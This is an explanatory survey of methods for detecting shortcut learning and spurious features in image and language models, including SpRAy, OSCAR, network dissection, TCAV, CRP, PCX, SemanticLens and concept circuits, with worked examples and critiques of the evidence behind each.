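1. Compute a heatmap for each image of the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP, but other attribution methods would also work.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small grid by adding up the scores in each cell. They used 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
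3. Link each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Write the links as a matrix called the graph Laplacian and calculate its eigenvalues.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters.
6. Assign the heatmaps to clusters and inspect examples from each.

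The Laplacian has one row and one column per heatmap. Each diagonal entry is the number of links that heatmap has, and every other entry is −1 if the two heatmaps are linked and 0 if they are not. For example, heatmaps A, B and C might all highlight the corner and be linked to one another, while D and E highlight the animal and are linked only to each other.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
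| A | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

An eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) gives zero in every row. The first row, for example, gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. This list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, and so is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The five eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. The number of zero eigenvalues always equals the number of groups that have no links between them, so there are two clusters here. The 1s in the two eigenvectors mark the heatmaps that belong to each cluster.

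Real groups usually have a few links between them. If C and D also share a weak link of strength 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.08, 2.05, 3 and 3.07. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump from 0.08 to 2.05 still indicates two clusters. As the groups overlap more, the jump becomes harder to see, and the number of clusters becomes a matter of judgement.

The linking rule also limits how rare a detectable strategy can be. Because every heatmap must link to k others, a group with k or fewer members always has links to heatmaps outside it. For 1,000 images, the natural logarithm gives a k of about 7, so a fault that affects seven images or fewer cannot form a separate cluster, though it could still matter in a medical dataset.

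### Horses, tags and hurdles

The horse classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique, rather than a deep network. It summarised local edge patterns in different parts of an image and passed the summary to a linear classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They used average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. On horses, the Fisher vector model scored 80.5 per cent and the deep network 81.6. Judged by these scores alone, the two models were about equally good at recognising horses.

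SpRAy found four clusters among the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horses. One highlighted the horse and its rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The last two highlighted the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, which came from a single online collection of horse pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves, the tagged ones did not form a separate group, because the tag covers few pixels and the photographs grouped by colour and composition. The deep network's heatmaps formed one connected group.

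They edited the photographs to check that the tag affected the predictions. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph made the Fisher vector model miss the horse but hardly changed the deep network's output. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model labelled it a horse. These edits are strong evidence that the tag alone could determine the Fisher vector model's prediction.

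Several of the same researchers had already found the tag by looking through heatmaps before using SpRAy, so the horse experiment shows only that clustering can recover a known problem. The number of clusters can also differ from the number of strategies. The model used the tag in the same way in upright and wide photographs, but stretching the heatmaps to a common square grid put the tag in different cells.

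The evidence about hurdles is weaker because Lapuschkin and colleagues compared photographs with and without hurdles rather than adding or removing them. Both models appeared to recognise horses better when a hurdle was present. They think the deep network did better because of the posture in these photographs rather than the hurdle. Photographers often photograph jumping horses from the front, and the network's heatmaps for such pictures highlighted the horse and the rider's knees but not the hurdle. Comparing groups of photographs cannot separate two features that occur together, so the only evidence of which one each model used came from the heatmaps.

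### Aeroplanes and padded borders

SpRAy did find a pattern in the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had not noticed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. This network accepts only square images, so the researchers had shrunk each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. For "aeroplane", the smallest eigenvalues had several large gaps between them, which suggested distinct strategies. In one small cluster, the heatmaps were bright along the top and bottom edges, where the padding was.

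They suspected that the network treated a smooth border as a sign of an aeroplane, since most photographs of aeroplanes in flight have plain sky at the edges. To test this, they made the images square in five other ways: mirroring the picture's contents, cropping, and filling the strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise, the opposite of a smooth border, lowered it most. Sky blue lowered it less than a random colour did, and in two examples it raised the score slightly.

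Cropping and mirroring change more than the border, so a second test on photographs without aeroplanes is useful. In that test, plain padding of a suitable colour raised the score for "aeroplane", while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. Padding at the top and bottom had more effect than padding at the sides, which makes sense because a camera pointed at the sky leaves out whatever is on the ground.

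The network uses the border to recognise aeroplanes but does not depend mainly on it to get the answer right, and most of the relevance for this class was on the aircraft. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera watching an empty sky might produce many false alarms. This is plausible, but their tests measured changes in scores, not errors in use.

SpRAy can also separate the phases of one system's behaviour over time. Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded about 95 seconds of a network playing Video Pinball, an Atari game, and clustered the heatmaps for successive moments. The main clusters matched phases of play. For roughly the first 30 per cent of the recording, the network steered the ball through a target at the top right exactly four times to gain an extra ball. It then spent about half the recording repeatedly sending the ball through a target at the top left. The heatmaps never highlighted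 the flippers, because the network moved the ball by nudging the table. Nudging is a sensible way to score points in the software, but a real machine would soon detect the tilting and end the turn.

### From 20 classes to 1,000

Reading the eigenvalues by eye is manageable for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores each class by how cleanly its heatmaps separate into clusters. It compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them and averages the result over different numbers of clusters.

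Suppose each heatmap is a point on a line, and the two clusters are {0, 1} and {9, 10}. The cluster means are 0.5 and 9.5, each 4.5 from the overall mean, so the spread between clusters is 2 × 4.5² = 40.5. Each point is 0.5 from its own cluster's mean, so the spread within clusters is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster spread is 40.5. If the clusters were {0, 4} and {6, 10}, the ratio would be 18/16, or about 1.1.

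Anders and colleagues applied this score to VGG-16 and inspected the classes that ranked highest. They found a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks, two watermarks on photographs of cartons, and shop mannequins wearing many of the stoles. The "laptop" class had a large cluster of almost identical computer-generated images of laptop lids, seen from the same angle against a white background.

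To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues judged for themselves which classes contained such artefacts among the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, classes with an artefact usually had higher scores than those without. In the other two sets, the ranking was close to chance, which they attribute to the small number of artefacts there. But having few artefacts makes the result noisier without systematically lowering it. The random set is the most representative of the three, so the experiment gives little reason to trust the score outside the top of the list. They accept that a low score does not guarantee that a class is free of artefacts.

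A high score doesn't prove that a model has a fault either. The same researchers also clustered attributions for units in inner layers, since these units may respond to a feature wherever it appears in the image. For "swimming trunks", the heatmaps separated best at an inner layer. The two clusters that contributed most to the score contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare torsos, which often accompany swimming trunks but don't define them. A program that reported only the most distinct cluster would have missed the torsos and wrongly flagged the trunks as a problem.

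For "laptop" and "mountain bike", by contrast, the heatmaps separated best at the input. The artefacts in these classes were simple, such as a grey border with a watermark. Anders and colleagues suggest that more complex artefacts separate better in deeper layers. Their three detailed examples fit this but are too few to establish a rule, so a user who doesn't know what to look for should probably search several layers.

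### Planting a fault to see if SpRAy finds it

In a more controlled test, Anders and colleagues planted the spurious feature themselves. They made ten versions of a handwritten-digit dataset. In each version, they coloured 20 per cent of the images of one digit and left everything else white. They then trained a network on each version. To test whether a network had learned the colour, they coloured every validation image and recorded how often the network still identified the digit. On uncoloured images, all ten networks were right at least 98 per cent of the time.

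SpRAy clearly succeeded for the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, where accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30 per cent and SpRAy separated the coloured training images from the white ones. For the digit 8, the network often classified images with the colour as 8, but SpRAy missed the fault because the separation score was close to zero. For the digit 1, the separation score was high although the colour caused comparatively few errors.

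Even the successes depended on keeping the red, green and blue scores separate. Many programs sum the three channels before displaying a heatmap, and clustering such heatmaps could easily hide a fault that involves only colour. The user has to decide which details to keep before knowing which ones matter.

Looking for unusual activations, without any attribution, seems even less reliable for finding this kind of fault. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane photographs in CIFAR-10 and applied an existing method that flags images with outlying activations. It detected the patched images barely better than chance. The same method worked perfectly when they put the patch on photographs from all classes and relabelled them as aeroplanes, because a cat stands out among aeroplanes more than a patched aeroplane does. They did not run SpRAy on these photographs,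 so the experiment does not compare the two methods directly.

### Similar heatmaps and similar reasons

Clustering cannot correct unfaithful heatmaps. If an attribution method highlights strong edges whatever the model does, SpRAy will sort the images by their edges, and the clusters may look just as distinct as ones that reflect real strategies. This concern applies to the aeroplane study, where Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the deep network's heatmaps using LRP's alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Sixt and colleagues found that this setting, among others, is largely insensitive to a network's later layers. The heatmaps therefore supported only a good guess about the border, which the padding tests confirmed.

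Anders and colleagues tested artefacts from the ImageNet clusters by pasting each one into every validation image and measuring the accuracy of a model that had received further training on 100 of the classes. The interlocking pattern from the "jigsaw puzzle" class made accuracy collapse, but the garbage truck watermark hardly affected it, despite having received high relevance. The heatmaps are not necessarily wrong, because the watermark may still raise the logit for "garbage truck" without raising it enough to overtake the correct class. But a developer with limited time should first fix the artefacts that change predictions, and the clusters alone don't identify them.

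SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so their similarity can be misleading even when the heatmaps are faithful. If each image is divided into three cells, a model might rely on a tag in the first cell of one image, the same tag in the second cell of another, and a horse in the third cell of a third. The heatmaps would be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair is √2 apart, so the two tag heatmaps are no more similar to each other than to the horse heatmap. Conversely, if a model relies on a tag in one photograph and on a hoof in the same corner of another, the shrunken heatmaps may be identical.

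The method works best on spurious features that stay in one place, such as watermarks and borders. A feature whose position varies between images, like a medical device in an X-ray, may be split across many clusters or fail to form one. Clustering attributions from inner layers could help, but it makes the clusters harder to interpret, because the user has to work out what each cluster has in common from the images alone.

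Someone must then decide whether a cluster represents a fault. Anders and colleagues treated the pattern of cuts in a jigsaw puzzle as an artefact, although that pattern is arguably what distinguishes a jigsaw puzzle of a panda from an ordinary picture of one. They acknowledge that such decisions need human judgement and knowledge of the subject. Their correction methods use the chosen clusters to label the affected images, so a wrong decision can remove a feature that the model ought to use.

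### The outline of the brain

Preparing medical images can also create a cue, as the aeroplane padding did. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) examined skull-stripping, in which software removes everything outside the brain from a scan. They used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They trained the same type of network on eight versions of the scans, with and without the skull, in greyscale and in pure black and white at three brightness thresholds. The black-and-white versions preserve shape but remove the contrast between grey and white matter, which can change in Alzheimer's disease.

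| Scans | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole head, shades of grey | 71.1 |
| Brain only, shades of grey | 81.6 |
| Brain only, black and white, lowest threshold | 78.1 |
| Brain only, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6 |
| Brain only, black and white, highest threshold | 81.6 |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, and then removing the shades of grey made little difference. The average heatmaps for the brain-only models also highlighted the brain's outline. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the outline created by skull-stripping rather than tissue texture, and call this a Clever Hans effect.

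The accuracies show that a network can reach about 80 per cent using shape alone. They do not show that the network trained on grey scans used only shape, because each black-and-white version had its own network. The test that retrains a network after deleting pixels has the same weakness. The heatmaps were meant to provide the missing evidence, but they came from LRP's positive-only rule, which is nearly insensitive to a network's later layers. For individual scans, the areas containing the top 10 per cent of relevance also overlapped by only 15 to 17 per cent between the grey and the black-and-white models. Tinauer and colleagues also clustered the heatmaps to study misclassified cases and similarities between models, but any flaws in the heatmaps carry over to the clusters.

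It is also unclear whether the outline is a spurious feature. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's shape contains valid information about the diagnosis. The outline would be spurious if the software made different mistakes on patients' scans than on healthy people's, and the network learned to use those mistakes to tell the two groups apart. Slightly enlarging or shrinking the brain mask and rerunning the trained network would test this more directly, as changing the padding did for aeroplanes.

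### Cues that people cannot see

Inspecting clusters works only if someone can recognise what the images have in common. Networks can identify a person's sex or race from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot name features that would let them do the same reliably. If one sex is more common among the patients in a dataset, a network might use sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Its heatmaps could then form a cluster that looks unremarkable even to an expert.

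*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that replaces visual inspection with a statistical comparison of three models. The first is the model under audit. The second performs the same task but is trained on balanced data, in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is about equally common in each class. The third predicts the attribute itself. For each model, OSCAR divides the heatmaps into regions, ranks the regions of each image by average score and takes each region's median rank over the test images.

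If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the model that predicts sex. Some resemblance is normal, however, because both may look at the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore subtracts whatever part of each ranking the balanced model's ranking can explain and correlates the remainders. This quantity is called a partial correlation. Consider a model that predicts whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, where 1 marks the most important region:

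| Region | Balanced model | Audited model | Model that predicts gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Forehead | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Eyes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Jaw | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns have an ordinary correlation of 0.8, which rises to 0.87 after the adjustment for the balanced model. The audited model differs from the balanced one in much the same way as the gender model does, mainly by giving the eyes more importance and the forehead less.

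Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs, on fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For the photographs and X-rays, they built training sets of 10,000 images where the label and the attribute matched in all but 50. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the photographs, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays, and 0.89 for the brain scans.

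As they added more images that broke the link, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs, while accuracy rose for the group where it was lowest. Achara and colleagues suggest that gender affects particular parts of a face, whereas signs of sex are spread more widely over a chest X-ray. The fall in correlation is the best evidence for OSCAR, because a method that always produced a high correlation would be useless.

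A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can predict the attribute from the model's internal activations. This test did not distinguish the models. On the celebrity photographs, one such classifier scored 0.982 for the most biased model and 0.972 for the balanced one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network can evidently represent a person's gender without relying on it much for the task.

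OSCAR can test a suspected attribute even when nobody knows its visible signs, but it can't find attributes that nobody has thought of. It needs labels for the attribute, enough data to train a balanced model, and images aligned so that the same region shows roughly the same thing in each. SpRAy needs no attribute labels and may reveal a visible cue that nobody suspected.

OSCAR's map of the implicated regions is also easy to misread, because a region scores highly if both models depart from the balanced model in the same direction, even when both give it less importance. In the example, the forehead contributes more than 60 per cent of the partial correlation although both models rank it last, so the brightest region on the map is not the location of the shortcut.

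The significance test may also make correlations look more significant than they are. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often an equally strong correlation arises by chance, which treats every region as independent evidence. But the main experiments used Grad-CAM, whose heatmap for a ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 values before enlargement. Dividing a 224 by 224 pixel image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 regions, all interpolated from those 49 values, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks. Shuffling whole patches of neighbouring regions together would be a fairer test. Many of the correlations reported here are so high that they would probably remain significant, but a weaker correlation in a real audit might not.

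## Explanations in terms of internal features and concepts

A heatmap shows where in an image the evidence lies, but not which features the model detected there. If it highlights the red stripe on a woodpecker's head, the model may have used the stripe's colour, its shape or both. The heatmap can't distinguish these cases because each pixel's score sums its contributions through all the units of the network. One unit may respond to red and another to narrow stripes, and their contributions are combined in the same score.

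Inner layers keep these contributions separate. Each channel of a convolutional layer responds to its own pattern, so per-channel scores help show what the model detected. Using these scores requires working out what each channel responds to. Methods for doing this start from different data, and only PCX and ADAG clearly take earlier explanations as input, as a meta-explanation does.

| Method | Result | Input |
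|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | A name for each unit | Activations and labelled image regions |
| Concept activation vectors | A class's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses | Activations and gradients |
| Concept relevance propagation (CRP) | A heatmap for each channel | One prediction |
| Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) | Typical patterns of channel relevance for a class | Relevance scores for many predictions |
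| SemanticLens | A searchable list of units | Example images for each unit, cropped using relevance |
| Vision concept circuits | A graph of features | Weights and activations |
| ADAG | Labelled groups of neurons | Attributions for many prompts |

### Network dissection

Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names a unit after the kind of image region that best matches its activity. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, describe the procedure. It needs images in which people or another program have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, such as "dog", "wheel" or "red". The researcher runs the network on these images, enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the pixels with the highest activations, commonly the top 0.5 per cent. The match with a concept is

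IoU = |N ∩ M| / |N ∪ M|,

where N is the set of pixels marked for the unit and M is the set labelled with the concept. This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels. If 80 of them lie within the 400 pixels labelled "dog", the match (intersection over union) is 80/420, or 0.19. If 70 of them lie within the 90 pixels labelled "nose", the match is 70/120, or 0.58, so the unit is named "nose". If noses had not been labelled, the unit would have been named "dog".

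A single name is also inadequate for a unit that responds to several things. If a unit has 100 active pixels, with 50 inside a 60-pixel "cat" region and 50 inside a separate 60-pixel "car" region, "cat" alone gives a match of 0.45, whereas "cat or car" gives 0.83. Later methods therefore search for logical formulas such as "(cat or car) and white". There are too many formulas to try them all, so most programs extend only a few of the best partial formulas at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the best formula of a limited length and form. The usual partial search missed the best formula in 10 to 40 per cent of cases when the labelled concepts overlapped.

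Even the best formula describes only when a unit is active. A unit that matches "snow" perfectly has no effect on the logit for "shovel" if the later layers don't use its output.

### Concept activation vectors

A network may represent a concept by a combination of units. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept. To find it, the user collects images that show the concept and others that don't, and trains a linear classifier on the layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The CAV is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the images that show the concept.

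The concept's sensitivity score for an image x is the gradient along this direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) is the list of the layer's activations, h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a logit, and v is the CAV, scaled to a length of 1. The score measures how fast the logit rises as the activations move in the concept's direction. Testing with CAVs (TCAV), a method that Kim and colleagues published in 2018, summarises these scores for a whole class by the share of its images for which S is positive.

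Because S is a gradient, it has the same limitations as a gradient map. It is zero where the logit has saturated, and it can be large for an image that contains none of the concept.

The result also depends on the example images. Suppose a layer has one unit for stripes and one for grass, and the gradient of the logit for "pyjamas" with respect to them is (1, −2). If the striped examples differ from the others only in their stripes, the CAV is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 1. If the striped examples are photographs of zebras on grass, the CAV might be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so stripes appear to lower the logit for "pyjamas".

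*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) compares TCAV with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. A probe shows only that the model encodes the concept, while TCAV also tests whether the model uses it. Both methods test only the concepts the user thinks of, so they can miss spurious features that nobody suspected.

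### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) restricts layer-wise relevance propagation to selected channels and requires no list of concepts. The backward pass starts from a logit as usual, but at a chosen layer CRP keeps the relevance of one or a few channels and sets the rest to zero. Continuing the pass to the pixels gives a heatmap for those channels alone.

For example, a logit of 9 might be divided into 6 for a "fur" channel and 3 for an "eye" channel. If the fur channel passes (5, 1) to two regions of the image and the eye channel passes (1, 2), the ordinary heatmap is their sum, (6, 3). The separate heatmaps show that the second region matters mainly because of the eye, and their totals show that fur contributed twice as much as the eye overall.

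This calculation doesn't identify what a channel stands for, such as fur, so people usually look at the images that activate the channel most. With CRP, they can instead select the images in which the channel received the most relevance for a class, because a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction. In one layer of VGG-16, four channels all responded to buttons and keys. For a photograph of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, and a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. The fourth channel was active but had no relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. Someone who looked only at activations might have concluded that the channels were redundant.

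The developers also tested whether people can use these explanations. They trained two image classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the picture. Participants recruited online saw explanations from one of five methods, with 25 people per method, and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Method | Correct when the border mattered (%) | Correct when it did not (%) |
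|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89 | 73 |
| Grad-CAM | 75 | 53 |
| Integrated gradients | 54 | 50 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in both columns. The people who saw integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident, and those who saw CRP rated its explanations the least clear. Testing how well people did is therefore better evidence than asking which method they preferred, which would have favoured the wrong methods. But the participants knew that the border was the suspected cue, so the study shows only that CRP helps people check a cue they already suspect.

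CRP's results also depend on its backward-pass rules. A channel's total relevance depends only on the layers above it, so positive-only rules should lose little class information for a channel near the output. To produce the channel's heatmap, however, CRP has to propagate that relevance through all the layers below, where these rules can blur the result.

### Prototypes of channel relevance

PCX clusters relevance scores of this kind. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, describe each prediction by a vector with one relevance score per channel. For each class, they then fit a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of the training images:

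p(ν) = λ₁ · N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + λₙ · N(ν; μₙ, Σₙ).

Here ν is the relevance vector, and each N is a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The weights λ add up to 1. Each Gaussian represents one way the model recognises the class, and its mean is called a prototype.

For a new prediction, p(ν) measures how typical the pattern is, and ν − μ shows how it differs from the nearest prototype μ. Suppose the flamingo prototype has relevance 0.4 for feathers, 0.4 for red and 0.1 for water, and a new photograph has 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The difference is (0, −0.2, 0.2), so the model relied less on red and more on water than it usually does for flamingos.

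These vectors contain no information about position, so a source tag produces much the same scores wherever it appears in the image. This removes a weakness of SpRAy, which is sensitive to position.

Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance with activation as a basis for prototypes by measuring how often the nearest prototype belonged to the right class within groups of eight related animal classes from ImageNet. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

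| Score for each channel | VGG-16 (%) | ResNet-18 (%) | EfficientNet-B0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| Gradient times input | 56.2 | 66.3 | 50.8 |
| LRP, mixture of rules | 42.3 | 56.5 | 50.2 |
| Largest activation | 27.5 | 39.5 | 36.1 |

The epsilon rule and gradient times input agree on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, as they should in networks with ReLUs, but differ on EfficientNet, which uses the smooth SiLU function. The mixture of rules separates the classes less well, which fits the trade-off between noise and class information found for LRP. Part of relevance's advantage over activation may arise because the program calculates relevance for a particular class's logit, so the vector already reflects that class's weights. Relevance had a much smaller advantage when measured by the fall in the logit after switching off the most important channels, for example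 12.2 against 11.9 on VGG-16.

PCX revealed many problems in ImageNet. Some prototypes consisted of mislabelled images, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car". The most characteristic feature of the "carton" prototype was a Chinese watermark, and in one cluster of unusual "carton" predictions the model used the features of cats sitting in boxes. Anders and colleagues had already found the carton watermarks with SpRAy, which clusters in a different way.

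The carton example also shows that a typical prediction can be unsound. If most training images have the watermark, a prediction based on it looks normal, and a correct prediction made without it may look like an outlier. Someone has to inspect the prototypes before using them to approve new predictions.

Unusual patterns still help detect images unlike the training data. For networks trained on bird photographs, PCX averaged 98.0 out of 100 at separating such images from ordinary ones, compared with 92.0 for a standard method based on the highest probability. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an existing method did slightly better than PCX. One blurred photograph went undetected because the model had learned to associate blur with Windsor ties, which appeared in many low-resolution training images. The main practical limits are that the user has to choose the number of prototypes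 and that the estimates of spread become unstable for classes with few images.

### Searching a network with SemanticLens

CRP and PCX require a person to look at example images and decide what each channel stands for, which is slow for a network with thousands of channels. SemanticLens uses a second model for this, similar to OpenAI's CLIP, that converts both images and text into vectors and places a picture of a dog near the word "dog". For each neuron, Dreyer and colleagues take the roughly 30 images that activate it most, use CRP to crop away the irrelevant parts, convert the crops into vectors and average them.

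A user can then search the network by typing a word. The program ranks neurons by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the word's vector, minus their similarity to the vector of an empty text. If no word on the user's list matches a neuron better than the empty text does, the neuron gets no label and becomes a candidate for inspection. The main advance over TCAV is that unexpected concepts at least show up as unlabelled neurons.

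In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, more than a hundred neurons matched "dog". Among the neurons relevant to the class "ox", the unlabeled ones responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which are common in the class's training photographs. To test whether these features matter, Dreyer and colleagues generated images that contained them but no ox, and compared the "ox" logits for these images with those for real ox photographs.

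In more than 98 per cent of comparisons, a randomly chosen ox photograph had a higher "ox" logit than a picture with only one of three features (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart). For pictures with all three, the figure fell to 91 per cent, and "ox" was among the model's five most likely classes for over half of them. The features raise the logit, but ox photographs still usually score higher, so the result does not show that the model recognises oxen mainly by their surroundings.

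In an audit of 26 further classes, every class had at least one relevant neuron that matched none of the concepts the researchers had listed as valid. For example, snow mattered for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". The result depends on the lists, since snow is a reasonable clue to a snow shovel, and on how the second model measures similarity. Dreyer and colleagues point out that zebra and boarfish stripes are similar in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use them quite differently.

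### Units that carry several meanings

All these methods are easier to interpret if each unit responds to one thing, but many units are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. CRP's developers found a channel in VGG-16 that detected faint white lettering in photographs of safes, whistles and can openers. It also detected whiskers in photographs of pumas and threads in photographs of spiders' webs. Calling it a watermark channel would be accurate for only some classes.

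Averaging makes polysemanticity a bigger problem for SemanticLens. If half of a neuron's example images have the vector (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), their average points halfway between the two. Its cosine similarity to each group is only 0.71, while a third concept that lies between them could match it perfectly. Dreyer and colleagues therefore split each neuron's examples into two clusters and define polysemanticity as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the clusters' vectors. This neuron would score 1, and a neuron with two identical clusters would score 0. They found several polysemantic units in VGG-16, and report that wider and more accurate networks tend to have more specialised units.

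The measure detects the problem but does not separate the meanings. One remedy is to train a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. This is meant to give each feature a single meaning. SemanticLens could label these features instead of neurons.

### Concept circuits in vision transformers

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use features of this kind to search automatically for spurious features in image models. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a transformer's MLPs. At each layer, it turns the MLP's input into 6,144 features, about 35 of them active, and uses these to approximate the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones.

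The trained transcoder's fixed weights determine how strongly one feature feeds into another. This strength is the dot product of the vector that the earlier feature writes and the vector that the later feature reads. Many strong connections join features that are almost never active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each strength by the proportion of cases in which both features are active. A connection of strength 5 between features that are active together 1 per cent of the time is reduced to 0.05, while a connection of strength 1 between features that are active together 20 per cent of the time is reduced only to 0.2. The result is a graph for the whole model, whereas an attribution graph describes one prediction.

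The weights were tested by replacing the ten most heavily weighted features for a class with their average values and measuring accuracy over 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60 to 22 per cent, and that of a transformer trained on ImageNet labels fell from 70 to 44. The accuracy of DINO, which learned from images without labels, fell from 76 to 62. Removing random features had little effect, and choosing features by strength alone or by joint activity alone reduced accuracy less than choosing them by both.

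To find spurious features, the program compares each feature's weight with how often the feature is active in images of the class. A feature that is often active counts as a proper sign of the class if its weight is large, and as uninformative if its weight is small. The program flags a feature as spurious if its weight is large but it is seldom active. It flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier work had also identified as spurious.

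Two classes are very little evidence, and the rule can clearly misjudge features. A spurious feature that appears in most images of a class, such as water around boats, would be accepted as valid, while a valid but rare one, such as unusual plumage, might be flagged as spurious. Chen and colleagues try to reduce the first problem by adding images from two other datasets, which helps only if the spurious feature is less common there. They also acknowledge that people still have to interpret the features, so the method automates only the selection of suspicious ones.

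A separate experiment tested whether the features isolate a spurious cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, land birds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water, and a classifier built on CLIP recognised only 48 per cent of waterbirds shown on land. The researchers compared the graphs for images with land and water backgrounds and switched off the features that appeared in only one of them. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose to 71 per cent, while accuracy for land birds on land fell from 98 to 95 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22 per cent, so the choice of features mattered. But the researchers already knew that the background was the cue, so this experiment does not test the automatic search.

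### Grouping neurons in a language model

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues automatically group and label the neurons in a language model's attribution graphs, using further attributions as data. For each prompt, they give every neuron in the graph two lists of scores, called attribution profiles. The input attribution measures how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output contribution measures how much the neuron contributed to each of the model's highest logits. Both are activations multiplied by gradients.

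People had usually named a neuron after the text on which it is most active and the tokens it directly promotes. This works only if the neuron's causes and effects are close by. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token. The profiles cover these distant effects, but they omit the marker at the start of the text, which receives most of the input attribution in later layers. Arora and colleagues suspect that the marker's large share is related to the tendency of attention to concentrate on the first token.

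Two neurons belong together if they respond to the same tokens and affect the same logits. For each prompt, the program calculates the cosine similarity of their input profiles, a, and of their output profiles, b. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), then averages the result over the prompts in which both neurons appear. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.5. If b is negative, the harmonic mean is zero, so neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions are not grouped together.

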